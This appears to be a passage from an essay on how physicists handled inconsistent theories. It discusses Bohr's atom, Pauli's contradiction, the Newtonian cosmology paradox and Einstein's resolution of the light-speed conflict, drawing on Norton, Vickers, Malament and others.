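Wien's result can be derived from very few physical assumptions. The entropy S of a beam could in principle depend on its energy E and its frequency f separately. Two observers in relative motion measure different values of E and f, but they agree on S. The only combinations of E and f they also agree on are E/f and functions of it, so S can depend only on E/f. Norton says this is essentially the whole content of Wien's result. A similar argument shows that the number of independent vibrations of the radiation at each frequency is proportional to f². Comparison with the imaginary case of zero-sized steps then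 gives the factor 8π/c³, and Planck's law follows.

Norton conjectures that this reduced theory is consistent but does not prove it. He does explain well why the original reasoning worked. The results that physicists borrowed from classical electrodynamics are true for every value of h, including zero, although at the time people could prove them only for zero. From this Norton draws the rule that only results that hold for every h may pass between the classical and quantum calculations. The rule is good for judging the old derivations, but physicists in 1900 could hardly have applied it, because they were still trying to find out which results hold for quantised systems.

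Norton also warns against a trivial version of his strategy. By the principle of explosion, an inconsistent theory entails every statement, so any consistent result somebody wants is itself a consistent part of the theory. Extracting Planck's law from the old quantum theory this way would explain nothing. He instead weakened classical electrodynamics, combined it with the other assumptions, and derived the law again.

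By 1912 physicists also had a strong reason to give up continuous energies rather than discrete ones. Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré had shown, under quite general statistical assumptions, that Planck's law holds only if the energies are discrete. A strict agent that restored consistency by going back to continuous energies would have lost Planck's law, which matched the measurements.

### Bohr's hydrogen atom

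When an electric discharge passes through hydrogen, the gas gives off light at a few sharp frequencies, which a prism or grating separates into lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the visible lines. In modern notation it is ν = R(1/2² − 1/n²), where ν is the frequency, n is 3, 4, 5 and so on, and R is a constant. The formula was very accurate, but nobody knew why it worked.

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom has a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus with electrons around it. An orbiting electron is always accelerating, because its direction keeps changing, and in classical electrodynamics an accelerating charge radiates. The electron should therefore lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in about 10⁻¹¹ seconds. In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913), Bohr assumed that an electron does not radiate in certain orbits, which he called stationary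 states, and emits light only when it passes from one to another. In *Bohr's First Theories of the Atom* (1985), Heilbron describes this as Bohr's characteristic method of identifying a theory's failures and exploiting them.

Take an electron of mass m and charge −e that moves at speed v in a circle of radius r around a nucleus of charge Ze. For hydrogen, Z = 1. The spectrum follows in five steps:

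1. *Force balance.* The electrical attraction keeps the electron in its circle, so Ze²/r² = mv²/r.
2. *Quantised angular momentum.* Only orbits with mvr = nh/2π are allowed, where n is a whole number.
3. *Orbits.* Solving these two equations for the radius gives r = n²h²/(4π²mZe²).
4. *Energy levels.* The kinetic energy ½mv² equals Ze²/2r by the force balance, and the potential energy is −Ze²/r. The total is −Ze²/2r, which is Eₙ = −2π²mZ²e⁴/(n²h²).
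5. *Frequency rule.* An electron that drops from level a to level b emits light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by h.

Therefore

ν = (2π²mZ²e⁴/h³) × (1/b² − 1/a²)

With Z = 1 and b = 2 this is Balmer's formula. Its constant, previously fitted to the spectral lines, is now R = 2π²me⁴/h³, which anyone could calculate from other experiments. Bohr got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, and the spectra gave 3.290 × 10¹⁵. He attributed the difference of about 6% to uncertainty in the measured constants. This was reasonable, because he had to calculate m from e and the measured ratio e/m, so R depends on the fifth power of e and a 1% error in e changes R by 5%. Modern values of the constants give 3.29 × 10¹⁵. The theory also gave the atom a diameter of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ cm, which was about right.

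The formula covered more than Balmer's lines. Setting b = 3 gives an infrared series that Friedrich Paschen had already observed. Bohr expected further series in the extreme ultraviolet for b = 1 and in the far infrared for b = 4, 5 and higher. Norton recounts in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that Theodore Lyman, Frederick Brackett and August Pfund reported lines from these series in 1914, 1922 and 1924. Bohr could also explain why astronomers had seen 33 lines of the Balmer series in some stars when laboratory tubes showed only 12. The width of an orbit grows as n², so the 33rd is over a thousand times as wide as the first, and only a very thin gas has room for it.

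The condition on angular momentum is now the standard starting point, but Bohr introduced it late in his paper, as a simple way of restating his result. He began by assuming, by analogy with Planck, that the energy released when a nucleus captures an electron is nh times half the electron's final frequency of revolution. The factor of a half looks arbitrary, so he gave a better argument for it. He reasoned that when an electron jumps between neighbouring very large orbits, the light should have the frequency at which the electron revolves, as classical electrodynamics implies, and only a factor of a half gives that result.

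Bohr used classical electrodynamics selectively, relying on it for large orbits and denying that it applied to small ones. Classically, the light should have the same frequency as the electron's revolution. This is nearly right for a jump from the 100th orbit to the 99th, where the light has a frequency of 2.03 × 10⁻⁶ R and the electron revolves at 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ R in the outer orbit and 2.06 × 10⁻⁶ R in the inner one. It is wrong for a jump from the second orbit to the first, where the light has a frequency of 0.75R but the electron revolves at 0.25R before the jump and 2R after it. As with Planck's law, Bohr borrowed a classical result without the reasoning behind it.

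### Ionised helium and the mass of the nucleus

In 1896 Edward Pickering found an unfamiliar series of lines in the light of the star ζ Puppis. They fitted Balmer's formula if n could be a whole number plus a half, so astronomers attributed them to hydrogen. Alfred Fowler produced the same lines in 1912 in a tube of hydrogen and helium.

Bohr's formula has no room for halves. But a helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so for a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons, Z² = 4 and the constant is 4R. With b = 4 the formula becomes

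ν = 4R(1/4² − 1/a²) = R(1/2² − 1/(a/2)²)

When a is odd, a/2 gives the missing half-integers, and when a is even, the lines nearly coincide with Balmer's. Bohr concluded that the lines came from helium.

Fowler objected that the measured frequencies differed from Bohr's by more than experimental error. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. The nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of mass, so the correct calculation replaces the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Helium's nucleus is about four times as heavy as hydrogen's, so the correction is smaller for helium, and the ratio between the two constants is about 4.0016 instead of exactly 4. *Chunk and permeate II* notes that the new calculation agreed better with the lines and predicted several that nobody had seen.

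Bohr dealt with this anomaly in a few lines of ordinary mechanics, without addressing the conflict with electrodynamics. If he had tried to resolve that conflict first, he would have explained the helium lines later.

### An orbit that should radiate

The conflict involves three statements:

1. Every accelerating charge radiates.
2. An electron in a stationary state is an accelerating charge.
3. An electron in a stationary state does not radiate.

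Bohr needed the orbiting electron to accelerate for his force balance, and he needed it not to radiate in a stationary state to keep the atom from collapsing. In classical electrodynamics, accelerating charges radiate. Bohr's derivation of the spectrum doesn't use this claim, but adding it to the other two immediately produces a contradiction.

Physicists could not simply discard classical electrodynamics, because they needed it to interpret spectra. A diffraction grating is a surface with many fine, evenly spaced lines. It makes light of a given wavelength bright in the directions where the paths from neighbouring lines differ by a whole number of wavelengths. A spectroscopist measures where a spectral line falls, uses the wave theory of light to calculate its wavelength, and converts this to a frequency. The measured value of 3.290 × 10¹⁵ therefore depended on classical optics, and so did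 any test of Bohr's theory.

*Chunk and permeate II* points out that Rutherford's atom is consistent with classical electrodynamics. Together they imply that atoms collapse, which disagrees with observation but is not a contradiction. Bohr removed this anomaly by adding the third statement, which contradicts the classical theory. A strict agent that kept all of classical electrodynamics in its working assumptions could have gone on using the version in which atoms collapse, but not the one that predicted the hydrogen spectrum.

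Brown and Priest divide the work on Bohr's atom into two chunks. One contains the quantum assumptions: the force balance, the permitted orbits, their stability and the frequency rule. The other contains classical electrodynamics. All five steps of the derivation take place in the quantum chunk. The classical chunk then relates the resulting frequencies to the positions of lines behind a grating. The law that accelerating charges radiate stays in the classical chunk, so nobody can apply it to the stationary states.

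Brown and Priest show that it isn't enough to check that a statement is consistent with the chunk it enters. In the classical chunk, "the orbiting electron does not radiate" is false, so classical logic makes "if the orbiting electron does not radiate, the Moon is hollow" true there. That statement is consistent with the quantum chunk, so it would pass the check and cross. But in the quantum chunk the electron does not radiate, and it follows that the Moon is hollow. The same argument can be used to prove that the Moon is not hollow.

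Their reconstruction starts from quantised angular momentum, so the derivation uses no classical electrodynamics. Bohr's argument about very large orbits would also need information to pass from the classical chunk to the quantum one, but only for large n. Such a rule is easy to write down today, but in 1913 the only reason to limit it to large orbits was that it gave the wrong frequencies for smaller ones.

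Norton objects more generally to explaining such episodes by unusual logics. He thinks scientists avoid explosion because of what they know about the content of their theories, and calls his account "content-driven" rather than "logic-driven". He seems to be right about how physicists decided what to borrow, but Brown and Priest's method is still a useful way to record those decisions.

### Was Bohr's theory inconsistent?

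The philosopher Imre Lakatos made Bohr's atom famous as a case of inconsistency. In a 1970 paper, he described Bohr's work as a research programme "progressing on inconsistent foundations". He used "research programme" to mean a series of theories that share a core of assumptions, and Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, confirms that Bohr's work was such a series. Bohr regarded his 1913 model as preliminary and began modifying it immediately. He kept the stationary states and the frequency rule, but around 1920 he abandoned the rings in which he had arranged the electrons of heavier atoms.

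Da Costa and French locate what they call the central inconsistency in the lowest orbit, where the electron should radiate but does not. Priest wrote in 2002 that Bohr's theory included both classical electrodynamic principles and quantum principles that contradicted them. Thomas Bartelborth had denied this in 1989. In his view, Bohr needed nothing from classical electrodynamics except the concept of electric charge and Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges at rest. Neither implies that an orbiting electron radiates.

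Ghins (2012), in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, sides with Bartelborth. He accepts that Bohr's theory contradicted classical electrodynamics, but classes this as a conflict between two theories rather than a contradiction within Bohr's own. He adds that nobody in the extensive literature has derived a statement and its denial from Bohr's formulas, and he puts the burden of proof on those who allege a contradiction. He acknowledges that this does not prove the theory consistent, but it is a fair challenge to people who use Bohr's atom as their main example of an inconsistent theory.

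Physicists at the time did not agree on how to describe Bohr's theory either. Robert Millikan wrote in 1917 that the non-radiating orbit "appears to conflict with ordinary electromagnetic theory", which places the conflict outside Bohr's theory. Rutherford was still calling the theory consistent in 1923. Brown has pointed out, however, that physicists used classical electrodynamics to describe the light that an atom emitted while using incompatible assumptions to explain how the atom emitted it. Vickers thinks they could do this without believing a contradiction, because those who took the quantum assumptions seriously came to regard the classical theory as an approximation. James Jeans wrote in 1924 that the complete system of dynamics to which quantum theory belonged "has not yet been found".

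If a theory is internally inconsistent only when assumptions that people use together contradict each other, Bartelborth and Ghins have the better case about the hydrogen spectrum of 1913. The calculation uses Coulomb's law, and the measurement uses the theory of waves passing a grating. Neither uses the law that every accelerating charge radiates. A strict agent could therefore have accepted Bohr's atom if it had listed only the assumptions that the work required, but it would have found a contradiction and rejected the theory if it had loaded "classical electrodynamics" as a single block.

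The evidence also supported some of Bohr's assumptions much better than others. In 1908 Walther Ritz noticed that adding or subtracting the frequencies of certain known lines gives the frequencies of other lines. For example, subtracting the first Balmer line from the second gives R(1/3² − 1/4²), and Paschen told Ritz he had observed a line there. Bohr's theory explains the pattern, because an electron that drops two levels loses the same energy in one jump as in two. Norton argues that the frequency rule and the observed lines are enough to infer that the energies are discrete. Nothing comparable supported the circular orbits. Neither the radius nor the frequency of revolution appears in the final formula for the energy levels, and Ghins thinks people had good reason to believe in the energies but not in the orbits.

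### Sommerfeld's fine structure

Spectroscopists had known since the 1880s that the red line of hydrogen is really a close pair of lines. Bohr's formula gives only one. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained this fine structure by allowing elliptical orbits and using Einstein's theory of relativity. An electron in a long, thin ellipse moves faster when it passes near the nucleus than an electron in a circle ever does, and the relativistic effect of this speed slightly lowers its energy. Sommerfeld gave each orbit a second whole number k, which measures its angular momentum and can be anything from 1 to n. To a very good approximation, the energies are

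E = −(hR/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − ¾)]

where α = 2πe²/hc, which is about 1/137. When n = 2, the circle (k = 2) and the ellipse (k = 1) differ in energy by hRα²/16. This splits the red line by about one part in 40,000. The effect is sixteen times as large for ionised helium, and Paschen's measurements of helium agreed well with the theory.

Sommerfeld, Paul Epstein and Karl Schwarzschild also explained how strong electric and magnetic fields shift the lines. Kramers (1919), one of Bohr's closest collaborators, reported that the extended theory accounted for the frequencies in all these cases.

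Yet the fine structure was poor evidence for the orbits. In 1928 Paul Dirac derived the same energy levels from a quantum theory without orbits, in which the electron has a property called spin that was unknown when Sommerfeld did his calculation. In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers finds it difficult to maintain that the success with ionised helium came from assumptions that were at least approximately true, and "almost certainly impossible" to maintain this for the fine structure. As with Kirchhoff's formula for diffraction, an accurate prediction justified using the theory but not believing everything in it.

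Sommerfeld had to leave out k = 0, because the ellipse then collapses into a straight line and the electron runs into the nucleus. Physicists therefore added a rule forbidding such orbits. The rule seemed harmless, but it later led to a contradiction that did not depend on classical electrodynamics.

### Ehrenfest's principle and Pauli's contradiction

When physicists began to consider non-circular orbits, they needed to know which properties of an orbit should come in whole-number steps. Ehrenfest offered the adiabatic principle as a guide: if the conditions around a system change slowly enough, a permitted motion turns into another permitted motion.

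A pendulum shows why this is plausible. If someone slowly shortens the string while the pendulum swings, its energy E and frequency f both rise, but the ratio E/f stays the same. So if E equals nhf at the start, it still equals nhf at the end, with the same n. A quantity that stays constant under slow changes is a good candidate for quantisation, because a slow change can't move it to a value between the allowed ones.

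Wolfgang Pauli showed that this principle clashed with the ban on orbits that reach the nucleus. The problem arises for a hydrogen atom in crossed fields, an electric and a magnetic field at an angle to each other. The argument has three premises:

1. Slow changes turn permitted orbits into permitted orbits.
2. No orbit in which the electron runs into the nucleus is permitted.
3. According to ordinary mechanics, slowly changing the crossed fields can turn certain permitted orbits into orbits in which the electron runs into the nucleus.

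The adiabatic principle permits the orbit at the end of such a change, but the ban does not. This is an internal contradiction even on Bartelborth's narrow reading, because all three premises belong to the quantum theory that physicists were using to calculate spectra. For this reason, Vickers (2008) concludes in *Bohr's Theory of the Atom* that the theory became inconsistent only in 1917, when the adiabatic principle was introduced.

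This date weakens the standard use of Bohr's atom as an argument for tolerance. The results on the hydrogen spectrum, the helium lines and the fine structure all came earlier, when the theory arguably conflicted only with another theory. A strict agent that kept its list of assumptions short could have obtained all three. Once someone found Pauli's contradiction, the strict rule would have required the agent to stop using the theory altogether. It would have done better to suspect the ban, which had much less independent support than the adiabatic principle.

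Quantum mechanics, which replaced the old theory, confirmed that suspicion. Pauli (1926), in *On the Hydrogen Spectrum from the Standpoint of the New Quantum Mechanics*, derived the Balmer levels from the theory that Werner Heisenberg had started the previous summer, and noted that the difficulty with crossed fields had disappeared. Quantum mechanics has states that correspond to the banned orbits. One of them is hydrogen's lowest state, which has zero orbital angular momentum, whereas Bohr's theory had given h/2π.

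### Failures before quantum mechanics

By the early 1920s the old theory was also giving wrong answers. It worked for atoms with one electron, but physicists could not get the right energy for ordinary helium, which has two. The theory also failed for the simplest molecule, which consists of two hydrogen nuclei sharing one electron. It did not explain the complicated patterns into which a magnetic field splits many spectral lines, and it could not predict on its own how bright the lines were, so physicists estimated brightness by comparison with classical electrodynamics.

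The orbits were becoming doubtful. To find the permitted orbits, physicists had to choose a coordinate system, and for hydrogen with no external field, two standard choices gave the same energies but different orbits. An electron's path cannot depend on the coordinates used to describe it, so this was another reason to trust the energies more than the orbits.

In a July 1925 paper, Heisenberg abandoned orbits and worked only with observable quantities, such as the frequencies and intensities of spectral lines. Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics followed in early 1926. It gave the right energies for hydrogen in an electric field and better intensities than the old theory had.

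Ghins credits the search for a coherent physics with producing quantum mechanics, and warns that praise for inconsistency should not hinder that search. The chronology suggests that the anomalies mattered at least as much. Physicists had known since 1913 that Bohr's theory conflicted with electrodynamics, but they tolerated the conflict for about ten years while the theory kept explaining new spectra. They became much more willing to abandon the orbits when the calculations for helium failed.

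### Lakatos on when to shelve a contradiction

Lakatos approved of leaving the conflict unresolved for a time. He compared Bohr's programme to a graft, because it grew on Maxwell's electrodynamics although the two were incompatible. Copernicus's astronomy had grown on Aristotle's physics in much the same way. Lakatos described three ways to respond to such a conflict. A conservative stops work on the new programme until the contradiction is repaired, which Lakatos considered irrational. An anarchist accepts the contradiction as a basic feature of nature. Lakatos thought the rational course was to exploit the new programme while still treating the contradiction as a problem that must be solved, and he thought this attitude had mostly prevailed before 1925.

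The strict rule is what Lakatos called the conservative position. He rejected it, but he still held that giving up on consistency means giving up on truth. He objected when Bohr argued, after 1925, that physicists must describe light and matter sometimes as waves and sometimes as particles, and that no single picture would ever replace the two. Lakatos thought that physicists were right to set this conflict aside for a time, but that Bohr was wrong to make it permanent.

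His defence of shelving is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on calling the 1913 theory inconsistent. The theory's conflict with well-tested electrodynamics was also a serious problem, and if physicists had waited for a solution, they would have gone without the explanations of the helium lines and the fine structure. His complaint about Bohr's later view is less convincing as a charge of inconsistency. By 1932 John von Neumann had put quantum mechanics into a rigorous mathematical form that covers both the wavelike and the particle-like experiments with the same equations. Physicists still disagree about what those equations mean, but they can calculate the spectrum of hydrogen without switching between contradictory assumptions.

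## Newtonian cosmology and special relativity, where the contradiction was removed

Bohr left the conflict with electrodynamics unresolved and kept calculating. In two other cases, physicists removed a contradiction by changing one of the assumptions behind it. One concerns gravity in an infinite universe, for which people proposed at least four repairs between 1895 and 1995. The other is the conflict over the speed of light, which Einstein resolved in 1905 with special relativity.

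### Gravity in an infinite, uniform universe

Newton's law of gravitation says that two masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart attract each other with a force Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. Suppose that space is infinite and that matter fills it with the same average density ρ everywhere. What is the total gravitational force on a body of mass m?

Norton (1992), in *A Paradox in Newtonian Gravitation Theory*, answers with two standard theorems. A spherical shell of matter exerts no net force on a body inside it, and a solid sphere attracts a body at its surface as if all its mass were at the centre. The calculation then takes four steps:

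1. Choose any point in space as a centre, and call its distance from the body r.
2. Draw a sphere around that centre with the body on its surface. The sphere contains a mass of (4/3)πr³ρ.
3. The sphere pulls the body towards the centre with a force of Gm × (4/3)πr³ρ/r², which is (4/3)πGρr for each unit of the body's mass.
4. Divide the rest of the universe into shells around the same centre. The body is inside all of them, so they add nothing.

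But the centre could be anywhere, and since the force grows with the distance r from the centre, a suitable choice of centre gives a force of any size in any direction. For example, a centre a million light years to the left gives a force to the left, and one two million light years to the right gives a force twice as large to the right.

Unlike the four-line proof that the Moon is hollow, this derivation contains no explicit contradiction, so someone could calculate an arbitrary force using ordinary physics without any sign that the theory is inconsistent.

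In *Is Newtonian Cosmology Really Inconsistent?* (1995), the philosopher David Malament replied to Norton that Newton's theory gives no force at all in this case, rather than contradictory forces. The sphere and shells are just one way of grouping the terms of an infinite sum that does not converge, like Grandi's series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. In a narrow cone extending out from the body, the amount of matter in each layer grows as r², while the pull of each piece falls as 1/r², so every layer pulls equally hard. The total pull is therefore infinite from both that side and the opposite side, and subtracting one infinity from the other has no defined result.

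Norton accepted the correction and restated the problem in *The Force of Newtonian Cosmology* (1995) as four claims that cannot all be true: Newton's mechanics, the inverse-square law, a uniform infinite universe, and a unique gravitational force on each body. Vickers (2009), in *Was Newtonian Cosmology Really Inconsistent?*, adds that Newton's mechanics already includes the claim of a unique force. By Newton's first law, a body either keeps a constant velocity or accelerates because a force acts on it, so there must be some definite force, even if it is zero.

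Vickers also derives a contradiction that does not depend on the infinite sum. If matter is the same everywhere and only matter causes gravity, the average force should be the same everywhere. But physicists also write Newton's law as Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = 4πGρ, which relates the gravitational potential φ to the density ρ at each place and rules out a uniform force where there is matter. Norton explains this by picturing gravity as lines of force, where the number of lines that end inside a region is proportional to the mass there. If the force were the same everywhere, as many lines would leave the region as enter it, so none would end there and the region would have to be empty. This seems to be the strongest version of the paradox, since Malament's point about sums does not apply to it. Bangu counts Newtonian cosmology, on a particular reading of its main claims, as one of the two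 clear contradictions in Vickers's book.

### Why it took two hundred years to notice

Newton published the law of gravitation in 1687, and the Munich astronomer Hugo von Seeliger pointed out the contradiction in 1895. Newton had come close to it in 1692, when the theologian Richard Bentley asked about gravity in an infinite universe. Newton answered that the pulls from all sides balance. Norton suspects that symmetry made Newton so sure of this that he never did the sum. Vickers thinks Newton may have tried the sum, found that it had no answer, and looked for another method.

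A contradiction arises only if one shows that no answer exists, which takes more than failing to find one. Before Cauchy's work in the 1820s, mathematicians did not understand series without a sum well enough to show this reliably. Vickers cites an unpublished 1684 essay in which Newton overlooked that an alternating series of this kind has no sum. Long after Cauchy, some people still concluded only that no answer had been found. The chemist Svante Arrhenius wrote in 1909 that Seeliger's argument proved only that "one cannot carry out the calculation by this method". David Layzer argued in 1954 that the force must be zero everywhere, and William McCrea replied a year later that a force has to exist before it can have any value, including zero.

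The question was also an odd one, because nobody needed to know the average force over a region so large that the clumping of stars no longer matters. By the nineteenth century mathematicians had better tools, but the experts on planetary motion had stopped discussing the universe as a whole. Vickers notes that Pierre-Simon Laplace, one of the founders of celestial mechanics, never conjectured about the structure of the universe.

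The contradiction also did not harm planetary astronomy. Astronomers observe how bodies move relative to one another, and in the uniform universe two bodies a distance d apart accelerate towards each other at (4/3)πGρd, wherever one puts the centre. With the density that cosmologists now estimate for matter, about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, this acceleration between the Sun and Neptune is less than a billionth of a billionth of that due to the Sun's pull on Neptune. Planetary astronomers also never used the assumption of infinite, uniform matter, so a strict agent that listed only the assumptions needed to predict an orbit would have found no contradiction among them.

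### Seeliger's correction and Mercury's orbit

In a follow-up paper of 1896, *Ueber das Newton'sche Gravitationsgesetz*, Seeliger wrote that either the universe contains infinite mass and Newton's law is not exact, or the law is exact and matter of finite density does not fill infinite regions. He saw no good reason to believe that matter was limited in this way, so he chose to treat the law as inexact. He argued that Newton's formula was purely empirical and that astronomers had tested it precisely only within the solar system.

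As an example of a law that would work, he multiplied Newton's force by a damping factor:

F = Gm₁m₂e^(−λr)/r²

If λ is positive, distant layers pull less than near ones. The total pull from each side is then finite, and in a uniform universe opposite sides cancel exactly. The damping can be far too weak for astronomers to detect. If it halved the force over a million light years, it would reduce the Sun's pull on Neptune by about three parts in ten billion.

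Seeliger did not propose this formula as the true law. He wrote that infinitely many laws would remove the contradiction, so the contradiction could not show which of them was right.

Seeliger did use the contradiction to argue against a rival. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, and about 40 seconds of arc per century of that rotation had no explanation. The American astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for it by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. Seeliger calculated that the same change agreed strikingly well with the measured orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars, better than his own damping factor did. But Hall's force falls off too slowly to make the infinite sums converge. Seeliger gave this objection more weight than the agreement with the measured orbits, which he put down to chance.

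Seeliger was right to distrust Hall's law. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, a new theory of gravity with no adjustable exponent. But Seeliger had expected a more ordinary cause, and Einstein's theory does not include his damping factor. Insisting on consistency helped him reject a wrong law, but it did not lead him to a better one.

### Einstein's universe of 1917

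In his popular book *Relativity*, Einstein credited Seeliger with the first detailed discussion of the problem. He explained that if Newton's law is exact, the stars must form a finite island in infinite space. He disliked this picture because the island would slowly empty as its light and stars escaped. He didn't much like Seeliger's change to Newton's law either, since it complicated the law without any basis in observation or theory.

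His technical paper of 1917, *Cosmological Considerations in the General Theory of Relativity*, begins with Poisson's equation and the question of what happens to the potential at infinity. As a Newtonian illustration, he added a term to the equation:

∇²φ − λφ = 4πGρ

This equation has the solution φ = −4πGρ/λ, which is the same everywhere. Since the gravitational force depends on how the potential changes from place to place, it is zero everywhere, as symmetry requires. Einstein then made a similar change to the equations of general relativity by adding what physicists now call the cosmological constant. The result was a static universe of finite volume with no edge. *Einstein's 1917 Static Model of the Universe* (O'Raifeartaigh, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2017) describes Einstein's paper as a natural next step from general relativity, so the Newtonian paradox was not his only reason for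 writing it.

Physics Today's *Albert Einstein and the origins of modern cosmology* points out that Einstein never used a rough density to estimate the size of this universe, which is puzzling because his equations linked its radius to its density. He recommended the model as "logically consistent" and left open whether it agreed with astronomical knowledge. By the end of the 1920s astronomers had found that distant galaxies are moving away, which contradicted the model, and in 1930 Arthur Eddington showed that the slightest disturbance would make Einstein's universe expand or collapse. Like Seeliger, Einstein had restored consistency with an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

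### The assumption Malament gave up

In 1934 Edward Milne and William McCrea let the matter in a Newtonian universe expand, and got the same equations of motion as relativistic cosmology. They calculated the force by dividing the matter into a sphere and shells around a chosen centre, apparently without realising that another centre would give a different force.

Norton defends the Newtonian cosmologists' choice of force in two ways. First, a finite ball of matter involves no contradiction, and letting the ball grow without limit gives their force. Second, the force agrees with general relativity. He concludes that people who work with an inconsistent theory are often estimating what an unknown, consistent theory would predict. This is a good account of what careful physicists do, though agreement with general relativity could guide only people who already had that theory.

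Malament found a repair that changes no observable prediction. Newtonian physicists had assumed that there is one correct way to divide a falling body's path into inertial motion, which is how the body would move without gravity, and a deflection caused by gravity. Malament treats this division as a convention. Moving the centre changes which bodies count as moving inertially and how much force acts on the others, but it does not change how any body moves relative to any other. Similarly, measuring from a different sea level changes the height of each mountain but not the difference in height between any two. An observer drifting along with the matter at any point sees everything else accelerate towards that point.

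Norton calls this the relativity of acceleration, and he uses the old paradox as an argument for it. Near the Sun, one division looks natural, because gravity should fade to nothing far away and be equally strong in every direction around the Sun. Someone thinking only about the solar system could therefore insist that this division is correct. In a uniform universe, however, no observation or theoretical principle favours any centre, and insisting that one is correct leads to the contradiction. Norton thinks this is the strongest argument for giving up the assumption that one division is correct, although people had discussed the paradox for decades without noticing the argument.

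Élie Cartan supplied the mathematics in the 1920s, when he rewrote Newtonian gravity as a curvature of spacetime, in imitation of general relativity. Rüede and Straumann (1996), in *On Newton-Cartan Cosmology*, find that this form gives Newtonian cosmology a sound conceptual basis. Saunders, in *Rethinking Newton's Principia*, goes further and argues that Newton's theory of motion never needed a standard of inertial motion. Malament's repair seems better than Seeliger's because it keeps both the successful law and the uniform universe. But it would have been very hard to find in 1895, before Einstein gave anyone a reason to doubt the distinction between inertial motion and free fall.

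### Light and the addition of velocities

Einstein had found the faulty assumption much faster in 1905. Three claims then had a good deal of support:

- **The relativity principle.** The laws of physics are the same for all observers who move at constant velocity relative to one another.
- **The light postulate.** Light in empty space always travels at the same speed c, about 300,000 kilometres per second, however its source moves.
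- **The classical addition of velocities.** If a train moves along a track at speed v, and something moves forward along the train at speed u, then it moves along the track at u + v.

If a flash of light overtakes a train travelling at 180,000 km/s, the light postulate implies that the flash moves along the track at 300,000 km/s. The addition rule then implies that it passes the passengers at 120,000 km/s. But the relativity principle implies that the light postulate holds for the passengers too, so they must measure 300,000 km/s. Together the three claims imply that the speed of the flash relative to the passengers both is and is not 120,000 km/s.

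Dropping any one of these assumptions removes the contradiction. Many physicists restricted the relativity principle. They held that light travels at c only relative to the ether, a medium supposed to fill space, although experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. In 1908 Ritz instead dropped the light postulate and let light inherit the speed of its source. Willem de Sitter objected in 1913 that light from a star in a double system would then travel faster while the star approached the Earth than while it receded. The star's orbit should therefore look distorted, but astronomers saw no such distortion.

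Einstein (1905) kept both the relativity principle and the light postulate, calling them "only apparently irreconcilable". He instead gave up an assumption about time on which the addition rule depends. Suppose the flash passes the back of the train at time zero. After a time t, the flash has gone ct along the track and the train has gone vt, so the flash is ct − vt ahead of the back of the train. Dividing by t gives c − v. But this divides a distance measured from the back of the train by a time measured on the track. The result is the speed that the passengers observe only if they and the people beside the track agree about distances and times, and nobody had thought that needed proof.

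Einstein defined what it means for two distant clocks to agree. Clocks A and B, at rest relative to each other, agree if, by their readings, light takes as long to go from A to B as from B to A. Passengers who set the clocks in a carriage this way find that a flash from the middle reaches both ends at the same moment. To someone beside the track, the back of the carriage moves towards the light and the front moves away from it, so the light reaches the back first. The passengers and the person beside the track disagree about which events are simultaneous, so they cannot be using the same time.

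If x and t are the position and time of an event measured from the track, the passengers' measurements are

x′ = γ(x − vt)  and  t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For the train at 180,000 km/s, γ is 1.25. After one second on the track's clocks, the flash is 300,000 km along the track. The passengers place it at 1.25 × (300,000 − 180,000) = 150,000 km, at a time of 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 seconds. Its speed for them is 150,000/0.5, which is 300,000 km/s.

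The new rule for adding velocities is

w = (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²)

Setting u = c gives w = c whatever the train's speed, so the three-way conflict disappears. A projectile fired forward at 180,000 km/s from the same train moves along the track at about 265,000 km/s instead of 360,000. At ordinary speeds the correction is tiny, which explains why the old rule had seemed beyond doubt. For a ball rolling forward at 10 metres per second along a train that moves at 30, the old and new rules give positions that differ by about the width of an atom after thirteen minutes.

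The new rule also explained the result of an 1851 experiment, in which Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through moving water and found that it gained somewhat less than half of the water's speed. The classical rule, applied directly, adds the water's full speed. Max von Laue showed in 1907 that Einstein's rule adds about 44% of it, in agreement with the experiment.

### Using a contradiction to find the faulty assumption

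A strict agent in 1905 would have had to stop using the three claims together, but any consistent set of claims would have satisfied the strict rule. The agent could have kept the ether and classical time and restricted the relativity principle, which would have been consistent but wrong. Einstein's response was so productive because he treated the contradiction as evidence about the assumptions and looked for one that people relied on but hadn't tested.

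Lorentz had published essentially the same transformation before Einstein, in 1904, and Poincaré had already described setting clocks by light signals. But Lorentz treated t′, which he called "local time", as a mathematical aid and still believed t was the only true time. He later named this belief as the main reason he had missed the theory of relativity. He was already calculating with the right assumption and only had to accept it as a description of the world.

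A list of the conflicting statements may not include the faulty assumption. The velocity addition rule assumed classical time, and Newton's mechanics assumed that there is a single correct way to divide free fall into inertial motion and gravitational acceleration. Neither assumption was stated, so someone had to check what each step of the derivation required. Programs that choose among conflicting axioms can only choose among those that somebody has written down.

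It also helps to ask how far the evidence for each assumption reaches. People had tested the addition rule only at speeds far below that of light, so it was reasonable to doubt it. But this method can mislead. Seeliger reasoned the same way when he noted that astronomers had tested Newton's law only in the solar system, and he ended up doubting the wrong thing. Einstein's new account of time had consequences that experimenters could check, from light in water to the behaviour of very fast electrons, whereas Seeliger had chosen a correction that nobody could expect to detect. Bohr, eight years after Einstein's paper, had no comparably doubtful assumption to investigate, so it was more reasonable for him to set the conflict aside.

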